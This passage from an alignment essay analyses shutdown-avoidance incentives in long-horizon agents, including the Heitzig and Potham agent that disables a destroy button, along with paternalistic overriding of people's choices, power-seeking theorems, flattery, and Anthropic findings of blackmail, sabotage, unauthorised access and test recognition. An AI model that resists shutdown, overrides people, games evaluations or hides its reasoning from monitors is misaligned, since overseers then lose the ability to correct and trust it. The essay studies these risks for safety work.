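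- Training on difficult cases can reduce flattery directly. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Claude Cuts Sycophancy 50% in New Relationship Guidance Models* reports that Anthropic generated relationship conversations designed to provoke it and trained on them. In stress tests, Claude Opus 4.7 flattered users half as often as Opus 4.6.
- Hindsight simulation has the best evidence from real people against false claims about a product, where the facts soon come out.

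OpenAI has added flattery tests to its launch process and says it will block a release on testers' judgement even when the trial results are good. The second change would have stopped the April 2025 update, but it relies on testers noticing a problem in their own conversations. They could easily miss a model that behaves badly with only one user in fifty.

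## Long horizons, power-seeking and paternalism

Testers who find a fault in an agent need to be able to switch it off. An agent with a long horizon may have a reason to stop them, even if its reward counts only other people's wellbeing. Suppose it adds one point to somebody's wellbeing at every step while it runs, and nothing after a shutdown. Staying on is then worth 1/(1−γ) points, the sum of all the discount weights, so the agent gains by staying on even if that means causing almost that many points of harm now. The table shows this limit and the weight that the same γ gives to wellbeing a year from now, with daily steps.

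| γ | Weight of wellbeing in a year | Harm the agent would do now to stay on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | practically 0 | up to 10 points |
| 0.99 | 0.03 | up to 100 points |
| 0.999 | 0.69 | up to 1,000 points |
| 0.9999 | 0.96 | up to 10,000 points |

An agent has to look far ahead to protect people's later wellbeing, but looking far ahead also makes its own survival more useful to it. Money, computing power and authority also become more useful, because their benefits come later.

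### Why many goals favour keeping options open

As Franzmeyer and colleagues observed, agents with very different goals tend to need the same things, a pattern researchers call instrumental convergence. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a version of it for reinforcement learning. They counted how many reward functions make an action optimal, so their argument doesn't depend on agents having human-like drives.

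In a small example graph, an agent starts at a fork. If it goes left, it enters a shutdown state and stays there forever. If it goes right, it walks down a corridor for T steps, then picks one of nine rooms and stays there forever. Each state has its own random reward between 0 and 1.

To compare the two directions, multiply both returns by 1−γ. Going left is then worth the shutdown state's reward. Going right is worth a weighted average of the corridor's rewards and the best room's reward, in which the room has weight γ^T. The corridor's rewards average 1/2, and the best of nine rooms averages 9/10. The chance that going right is optimal works out to

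1/2 + 0.4·γ^T

| γ | Rooms 1 step away | Rooms 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 86% | 50% |
| 0.99 | 90% | 65% |
| 0.999 | 90% | 86% |
| approaching 1 | 90% | 90% |

At γ = 0, the agent compares only the two neighbouring states, so neither direction has an advantage. As γ approaches 1, only the final state matters, and the shutdown state is the best of the ten final states one time in ten. The further away the options are, the closer γ must be to 1 before they affect the agent's choice.

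For an agent that maximises its average reward, the proof doesn't need random rewards. If a reward function makes shutdown the best final state, swapping shutdown's reward with that of one of the rooms makes going right best. Every reward function that favours shutdown can therefore be paired with one that favours going right, so at least half of the possible rearrangements favour going right. In this graph, nine tenths do.

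Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game *Pac-Man*. If a ghost is just to the player's left, going left leads to a single "game over" state, while other directions keep thousands of final situations reachable. Most reward functions therefore favour staying alive, including many that have nothing to do with the game's score.

The theorem on avoiding shutdown covers only average reward, the γ = 1 case. For γ below but close enough to 1, the paper proves the narrower result that actions which gain power at γ = 1 still do so. An agent's power in a state is the return it could get from there, averaged over many reward functions and adjusted for the discount. The authors only conjecture that optimal agents with γ close to 1 would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense.

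### What the theorems leave open

Gaining power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's examples, a step to a state with a power of 2/3 is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, even though another step leads to a state with a power of 3/4.

Trained agents are also rarely optimal, and they seldom see the whole state of the world. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) therefore extend the argument to "retargetable" decision-makers, whose choices change when somebody changes their target. Many imperfect ways of choosing have this property. *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems* describes earlier extensions, such as dropping the assumption that agents care equally about all future times.

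A more serious objection is that designers do not pick reward functions at random. Turner and colleagues accept this, but reply that it may be hard to find a reward function that avoids harmful power-seeking. In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad questions how relevant such theorems are to the risk of an AI catastrophe.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a middle position. He considers any agent that maximises the expected value of some final outcome, without assuming that it maximises a discounted sum of rewards. If one situation offers every prospect that another offers and some extra ones, an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first situation extends the available prospects in every direction, as more money might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept some risk to get there.

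Real choices usually open some prospects and close others. Tarsney proves that for such choices, no measure of power can always predict what an agent with unknown goals will do. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one, leaving the other nine equally likely, or raise the chance of one to 1/4, leaving the others at 1/12 each.

| Agent | Value of ruling one out | Value of making one likelier |
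|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, nine are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The two agents want different kinds of power, so we can't predict which option either will choose just from knowing that both want power. Tarsney concludes that the argument is most predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, because such power is useful for almost any goal. It is less predictive for agents in a world with many strong rivals, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options.

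One agent's power also need not reduce anyone else's. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, all so deferential that they would accept whatever topping any one of them suggested. Each therefore has complete control over the order. An agent's power is most likely to come at other people's expense when people want different things and won't give way.

Once a designer has written a reward function, these theorems matter less than the reward itself. The designer can calculate what the agent would gain by staying on, as in the first table, without asking what most other reward functions would favour. In an interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI safety research, Turner said that, partly because of this work, he saw maximising an objective as an "unnatural or improper frame" for getting the alignment properties we want.

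### The case against capable long-term planners

Michael Cohen and four co-authors, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (*Science*, 2024) that a sufficiently capable agent that plans far ahead to maximise its reward would have an incentive to take control of that reward and keep people from withholding it. They argue that testing could not rule this out, because a capable agent might recognise the test and behave well until it was over, and a test that gave it a real opportunity to escape control would itself be dangerous. They therefore propose that governments prohibit developers from building such agents and control the resources needed to build them.

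The point about testing is hard to answer, because the agent has most reason to behave well when people are deciding whether to keep it. But a ban would rule out the agents best able to prevent slow harms. The size of that loss depends on how well people can supply the foresight themselves, as the overseer does under MONA.

### Pause buttons and destroy buttons

An agent rewarded for people's power still has an interest in survival. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who has x bits of power alone and y bits with the agent's help. The agent can enable only a pause button, enable both a pause and a destroy button, or disable both. Each working button adds one bit to the person's power by giving them another choice. The agent assumes that at each step the person will keep it paused with probability p and destroy it with probability q.

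They find that for most values, the agent enables the pause button but disables the destroy button, because a pause only interrupts its help for a while and destruction would end it permanently. If pauses are too likely, or its help is too valuable, it disables the pause button as well. It leaves both buttons working only if it thinks the person is very unlikely to destroy it.

The conditions in their appendix need correcting. Their objective raises 2 to the power of minus the number of bits, but the appendix raises the number of bits itself to a negative power. With the objective's own formula and η = ξ = 1, the agent prefers enabling the pause button to disabling both if

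γp < 1/(2^(y−x) − 1)

In the appendix's example, the person has 90 bits alone and 100 with help, and γ is 0.99. The published limit on p is about 1 in 11, but the corrected limit is about 1 in 1,000. The general finding still holds, but an agent that considers itself very helpful will tolerate far fewer pauses than the paper suggests.

The next table gives the corrected limits for an agent whose help is worth two bits. The last column assumes a 5% chance of a pause at each step.

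| γ | Prefers a pause button to none if p is below | Also enables the destroy button if q is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 37% | 0.92% |
| 0.99 | 34% | 0.085% |
| 0.999 | 33% | 0.0084% |

A longer horizon hardly changes how the agent treats the pause button, because the extra choice and the interruptions both recur at every step. But it makes the agent accept less risk from the destroy button, because destruction would end more future help. Each tenfold increase in the effective horizon reduces the chance of destruction that the agent will accept by a factor of about ten.

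Heitzig and Potham defend this resistance in the same way they defend manipulation, by arguing that it happens only when it increases measured human power. This defence is less convincing because the measure or the agent's model could be wrong. People often want to destroy a machine because something is wrong with it, but in this example the person is equally likely to press the button whether the agent is helping or doing damage, so a press gives no information about whether something is wrong.

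They do suggest that it could help to include in the agent's model a small chance, at each step, that the agent turns into one that minimises human power. The agent would then place some value on people's ability to destroy it. They have not tested this, and the agent would still weigh that value against the help it expects to give.

The agent can also gain power without trying to. Heitzig and Potham give the example of an agent that does research and shares all its findings, some of which only it can understand. People gain from the findings they can use, but the agent gains more.

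### Overriding choices and withholding means

An agent that cares about someone's future may act against what that person wants now. Suppose the reward includes health, and a smoker's habit will reduce their wellbeing by one point a day, starting in 1,000 days and never ending. Cancelling their cigarette order would prevent this but upset them by 50 points today. At γ = 0.99, the later loss counts for only 0.004 points, so the agent leaves the order alone. At γ = 0.999, it counts for about 368 points, so the agent cancels the order. The agent with the lower γ respects the smoker's choice only because it gives the future illness almost no weight.

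Rewarding agency instead of health doesn't solve this. Heitzig and Potham expect their agent to provide something dangerous only if it believes the person will most probably not come to harm. For example, suppose someone has two bits of power and climbing gear would raise this to three, but each day with the gear carries a small chance of an accident that would permanently leave them with no power. With η = ξ = 1, the agent provides the gear if the daily chance is below about (1−γ)/6, which is 1 in 600 at γ = 0.99 and 1 in 60,000 at γ = 0.9999.

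This calculation leaves out the climber's love of climbing, because the agent ignores which goals people actually have. That makes the agent harder to manipulate into serving a mistaken goal, but it also means a person can't justify a risk by explaining why it is worth taking. The agent's reluctance is easier to defend when the danger is to others. Heitzig and Potham expect the agent to be even less willing to give people the means to endanger others, because it gives extra weight to people with little power.

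A designer could allow the agent to warn people, explain the risk and ask for confirmation, but forbid it from blocking an adult's informed choice about their own life. The agent would then fail to prevent some serious harm, but people would keep control over their lives even when its forecasts were wrong.

### Losing options to a helpful system

People can also lose agency to a system that neither resists shutdown nor overrides them. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* argues that this can happen even when the system is truthful and does what its user intends, because its recommendations influence what the user will want later.

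In the paper's simulations, a person chooses among four options with equal average rewards. One gives 1 point every time, and the others give 4, 10 or 100 points with chances of 25%, 10% and 1%, respectively. In the first simulation, the person chooses at random while a learning system estimates which option is best. Over ten runs of 10,000 steps, the system rated the four options best 23%, 28%, 31% and 18% of the time. These differences came from luck, because rare large rewards make the estimates fluctuate.

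In the next simulation, the person's values drift at random, and the person keeps using most of the options. The researchers then add a system that recommends the option it estimates the person values most and slightly increases how much the person values it. Each increase is 1/200 the size of the random influence, yet the person ends up choosing a single option almost all the time.

Such small nudges can matter because they consistently push in the same direction. Ten thousand independent random pushes mostly cancel out, typically leaving a net total of about 100 pushes. Ten thousand nudges, each 1/200 the size of a push, add up to 50 pushes if they all favour the same option.

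A system that knew only the person's original values still narrowed their choices, but less. A hard limit on how far the system could lower an option's value preserved the choices better, as one would expect.

The paper concludes that systems aligned with people's intentions converge on removing options. Its simulations show only that a helpful system can narrow people's choices without planning to, so a short horizon does not protect against this. The researchers programmed the nudge rather than letting the system discover that narrowing someone's choices would be advantageous. The model also leaves out anything that would counteract the nudge, such as boredom or a friend's advice.

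### What each remedy gives up

**Short horizons.** A lower discount factor γ makes staying switched on and gathering resources less valuable to the agent, but someone else then has to consider the long-term consequences. A short-sighted agent may still seek lasting control if it brings immediate reward.

**Soft maximisation.** Heitzig and Potham let their agent choose partly at random because their measure may miss something important about power, and fully maximising a flawed measure could be disastrous. In their 2025 test, an agent that chose this way (β = 5) still fetched a key, unlocked a door and moved out of the person's way in all five training runs.

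The protection is weakest when the agent is badly mistaken. With β = 5, if it wrongly estimates that disabling a button halves the total disempowerment D, it will disable the button about 97% of the time. Random choices are also risky in a long task. If the agent correctly estimates that one of two actions is twice as bad as the other, it still picks the worse one 3% of the time. If it faces the same choice at each of 100 steps and cannot undo the worse action, it has about a 95% chance of taking that action at least once. Designers should therefore not rely on soft maximisation for irreversible actions.

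Alamdari and colleagues' loss-only rule gives the agent no reason to do more good, and so no reason to keep running merely to do it. Once people depend on the agent, however, it again has a reason to avoid shutdown, because their starting level includes its help and losing that help would count as a loss. The rule also gives the agent a reason to control anything else that might cause losses, much like the agent that took the sushi. Comparing each action with doing nothing reduces this problem but handles delayed harm badly.

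**Explicit agency terms.** *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* proposes adding a separate score for the goals that remain open to everyone affected. If an action lowers a goal's value, the formula multiplies the remaining value by a penalty factor. This makes it harder for a large gain in one goal to offset the loss of another, but the formula compares only one step with the next. With a factor of 0.5, a goal that falls from 10 to 5 counts as 2.5 on that step. If it stays at 5 on the next step, it counts as 5, so the penalty ends even though the person never regains the lost half. A goal that falls only from 10 to 9.9 counts as 4.95, so a trivial loss lowers the score about two thirds as much as halving the goal's value does.

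A fixed minimum for each goal, much like the hard limit in the simulation, would avoid both problems. But the designer would have to decide which goals should have one and how high to set it, and the agent would have to leave some useful things undone. These drawbacks are probably acceptable when protecting a few basic abilities, such as being able to stop the agent, but not when protecting every option a person might lose.

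## Whether the trained agent adopts the intended aim

A designer could write all of these limits into the reward and still get an agent that pursues something else. Training makes rewarded actions more likely, but it doesn't copy the reward function into the agent. Two aims that lead to the same actions during training earn the same reward, so the designer cannot tell from the reward which one the agent has learned.

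### Three aims behind one behaviour

Suppose that the first worker in the workshop trains on a reward that includes the second worker's expected return, and learns to put the key back in its usual place. It could have learned to help the second worker, to get a high score, or simply to put keys in that place. In a small simulated world that the agent explores completely, the difference hardly matters, because the agent learns the best action for every situation it can meet. It matters when something changes:

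| Change after training | Wants to help the second worker | Wants the score | Has learned a habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The second worker can't reach the usual place, but the value function assumes they can | Leaves the key within reach | Uses the usual place | Uses the usual place |
| Nobody is scoring the first worker any more | Returns the key | Keeps the key | Returns the key |

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues an aim that matched the intended one only in training. In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward itself favours the wrong action.

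People's aims can also differ from what their brains reward. An addictive drug would feel very rewarding, but many people refuse to try it because they don't want to become addicted. Refusing is good for them, but anyone predicting their behaviour from the reward alone would get it wrong.

The γ used in training does not fix the agent's time preference either. A MONA agent trains as if γ were 0, but it can still learn to prepare for the distant future if its overseer approves of this. For a language model, training with γ = 1 is weak evidence of how the model will weigh next week against next year. The model may also have picked up human impatience from the human writing it was trained on.

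### Byrnes's case for studying social instincts

In *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, Steven Byrnes (2025) argues that researchers have neglected the choice of reward. He says a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning will probably have a few paragraphs on what the reward should be, with the rest on how to maximise it. He expects a powerful agent with the wrong reward to be indifferent to whether people live or die, and thinks nobody yet knows the right reward.

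He illustrates the difficulty with a penalty for lying. The reward function can penalise only the lies it detects, so in practice it penalises getting caught. A reward for later wellbeing has the same weakness, because training rewards whatever the designer's estimate counts as wellbeing.

Byrnes looks for a solution in the human brain. According to his model in *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, some parts of the brain learn during a person's life. Others, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, supply inborn drives, such as avoiding pain, that work like a reward function. Some of these drives make people kind at least some of the time, and he hopes understanding how will help designers write better rewards.

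In *Social drives 1*, he proposes that one brain circuit produces two important rewards:

- Sympathy reward makes it pleasant when friends or people you admire seem happy, and unpleasant when they seem to suffer.
- Approval reward makes it pleasant when such people think well of you, and unpleasant when they think badly of you.

If the other person feels like an enemy, the same circuit makes their suffering pleasant and creates an urge to pick fights with them.

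Byrnes also explains how people can feel sympathy for someone they can't see. If the brain penalised only the sight of a spider, you would soon learn to close your eyes. He thinks the reward system avoids this because it contains a learned predictor of its own, so believing a spider is nearby also triggers a penalty. In the same way, you can feel bad because you believe a distant friend is suffering.

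An AI tutor cannot yet observe the test its pupil will take in the summer. If its reward depends only on today's lesson, the tutor has no reason to care about the test. A reward that depended on the tutor's own belief that the pupil will fail could give it a reason, but the designer would need a reliable way to read that belief from the tutor's internal activity.

Byrnes acknowledges that sympathy is an unreliable guide to other people's good. People look away from suffering, decide that the victim is unimportant, or persuade themselves that the person is fine. They may want for others what they would like themselves, much like the robot in Bussmann and colleagues' experiments. They may comfort a friend in a way that leaves the friend worse off later. Byrnes thinks approval reward counteracts some of these failures, because people like to imagine that others see them as compassionate. But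 rewarding approval can also lead to flattery, as it did in models trained on user ratings. Copying both instincts into an agent would therefore not be enough to protect people's later wellbeing.

### Objections and replies

To support his interest in the brain, Byrnes argues that a person can learn to drive in about a week, while self-driving cars took dozens of experts 15 years and $5 billion. One reader objected that new drivers have grown up around cars, and that engineers have spent a century adapting roads to human abilities. Another thought that differences in reward explained little of the gap. These objections weaken the comparison, but Byrnes's main argument depends only on the fact that people are sometimes kind.

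A reader also asked Byrnes why he believes the brain uses reinforcement learning at all. He replied that this is controversial, largely because people define the term differently. The brain doesn't use reinforcement learning if the term covers only the algorithms in current AI papers, but it may in the older, broader sense from psychology, which concerns how the results of an action make it more or less likely in future.

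In a related discussion, someone suggested using simulated worlds with many agents to search for reward functions that work. Byrnes agreed that some settings will need trial and error, but argued that a search is useless if every candidate leads to dangerous behaviour, so researchers first need a theory that supplies some good candidates.

It is less clear how much of this applies to language models. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions*, Byrnes describes a dispute between people who expect powerful AI systems to pursue their aims ruthlessly and people who point out that humans and language models often don't. His proposal is mainly about future agents that rely much more on reinforcement learning. One reader replied that the same questions arise for language models, because reinforcement learning is a growing part of their training and often uses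 a second model to turn written principles into scores. That is a good reason to study the rewards used for language models too. But these models also learn from human writing, which may already give them some of the dispositions that Byrnes wants a reward to create.

The proposal is a hypothesis about the brain, and nobody has yet turned it into a reward function for an AI system. Byrnes says it needs much more experimental data.

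### Language models' choices about money

*Utility Engineering* measured models' time preferences by asking them to choose between $1,000 now and a sum from $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, the researchers estimated the later sum that the model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that sum was $2,000, for example, the delay had halved the money's value. GPT-4o's choices closely followed a hyperbolic curve, and such curves generally fitted larger models better.

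The researchers concluded that these models give considerable weight to the future, but the shape of the curve does not prove this. A dollar 60 months away on a hyperbolic curve keeps 63% of its value if k is 0.01 per month, but less than 2% if k is 1. They also left out models whose choices did not produce a consistent curve.

Such inconsistency may be common. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports how often models chose a larger, later payment. Most of the models, including several that reason before answering, did not show the expected pattern of waiting more often for a bigger premium and less often when the delay was longer.

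In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire and found that language models were more patient than people. The models' discount rate, k, was below 0.005, compared with about 0.013 for people. If k is per day, a payment loses half its value after about 77 days for people and more than 200 days for the models. But the results were unstable. Reasoning step by step made a 4-billion-parameter model more impatient and an 8-billion-parameter model oddly patient.

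The researchers also gave 30 models a choice between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the smaller payment could arrive in time. Qwen3-4B, the model they studied most closely, still chose the larger payment about half the time, mainly because of the order of the options. Only the smaller Claude models and the strongest models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. The smaller Claude models relied on a simple rule that failed at longer horizons.

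Even consistent choices about money would reveal little about concern for people's later wellbeing:

- Money can earn interest. At 5% a year, $1,000 becomes about $1,276 in five years. Somebody who gives later wellbeing full weight should therefore still prefer $1,000 now to $1,200 in five years.
- The amount matters. As *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025) notes, people discount large sums less steeply than small ones, so a rate measured for one amount may not apply to another.
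- The chooser usually gets the money. A patient investor may care a great deal about their own retirement and not at all about their customers.
- A stated choice is not an action. In *Utility Engineering*, even the largest models gave their highest-ranked option in only a little over 60% of their answers to open-ended questions.

### Does training carry over to new situations?

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied whether Anthropic could train a model to behave well in situations unlike its training data. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The model misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then trained copies of it on different sets of examples.

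| Additional training | Size of training set | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the test, in which the model behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with more of the model's ethical reasoning | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

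Although the model never had to act in the advice conversations, they worked as well as a set of test-like dilemmas 28 times as large. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal, since misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution.

Training on dilemmas like those in the test lowered the rate measured on that test but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of those audits. In another experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The benefits of training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

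This is good evidence that some training carries over, but the models did not fully adopt the intended aims. Before the extra training, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. After training on the constitution, models still answered differently when asked what Claude thinks than when asked what they themselves think. Their good behaviour may therefore depend partly on playing a particular character. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods prevent reward hacking, and they did not test concern for people's later wellbeing.

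Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gives a less optimistic account from the same company. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets and picked out the best, so their results show what careful training can achieve. This is compatible with Lindsey's account of what often happens.

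Later problems support Lindsey's caution. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses security tests in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The company blamed both poor operational security and the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task. In July 2026, Anthropic also presented cases in which models from several developers sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

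Developers can often improve the behaviour they measure. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude found training methods that improved benchmark results for all ten kinds of failure it worked on. But Anthropic did not test whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

### Testing for concern that nobody rewards

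Removing the scorer, as in the second row of the workshop table, would identify an agent that wants only the score, but only if the agent believes nobody is scoring it. When both workers are present, returning the key takes one point and saves 90. With α₁ = α₂ = 1, an agent that cares only about its score will therefore still return the key if it thinks the chance of a hidden scorer is greater than 1 in 90.

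Real models do recognise tests. The talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* describes how Claude Sonnet 4.5 appeared 0% misaligned in Anthropic's evaluations but had realised that they were tests. Testers therefore need realistic situations and some measure of whether the model suspects it is being tested.

To test for concern about later harm, they could give a coding agent a shortcut that passes today's checks but later deletes a simulated customer's records. They should vary the delay separately from whether a grader will see the damage:

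| Harm to the customer | Cares about the customer at any time | Cares, but discounts steeply | Wants only the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomorrow, and a grader will see it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Avoids it |
| Tomorrow, and no grader will see it | Avoids it | Avoids it | Takes the shortcut |
| In five years, and a grader will see it | Avoids it | Takes the shortcut | Avoids it |
| In five years, and no grader will see it | Avoids it | Takes the shortcut | Takes the shortcut |

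In the third row, the agent is assumed to give full weight to a score it receives in five years. If testers used only the last row, they could not tell an impatient agent from one that wants only the score. They should also use kinds of harm that did not appear in training, since an agent could avoid familiar kinds out of habit.

Reading the agent's written reasoning may help, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing its reasoning down. Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. Rios-Sialer and colleagues used the activity at one layer of Qwen3-4B to tell, with 99.2% accuracy, whether the model was leaning towards a short-term or a long-term option. Changing the activity at that layer had little effect on the model's choices, but changes a few layers earlier raised the odds of a long-term answer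 by a factor of up to about 3.4. Finding a representation of someone's future inside an agent would therefore not prove that the agent acts on it.

Designers also need to keep these tests out of the training data. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training on cases like the test can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common.
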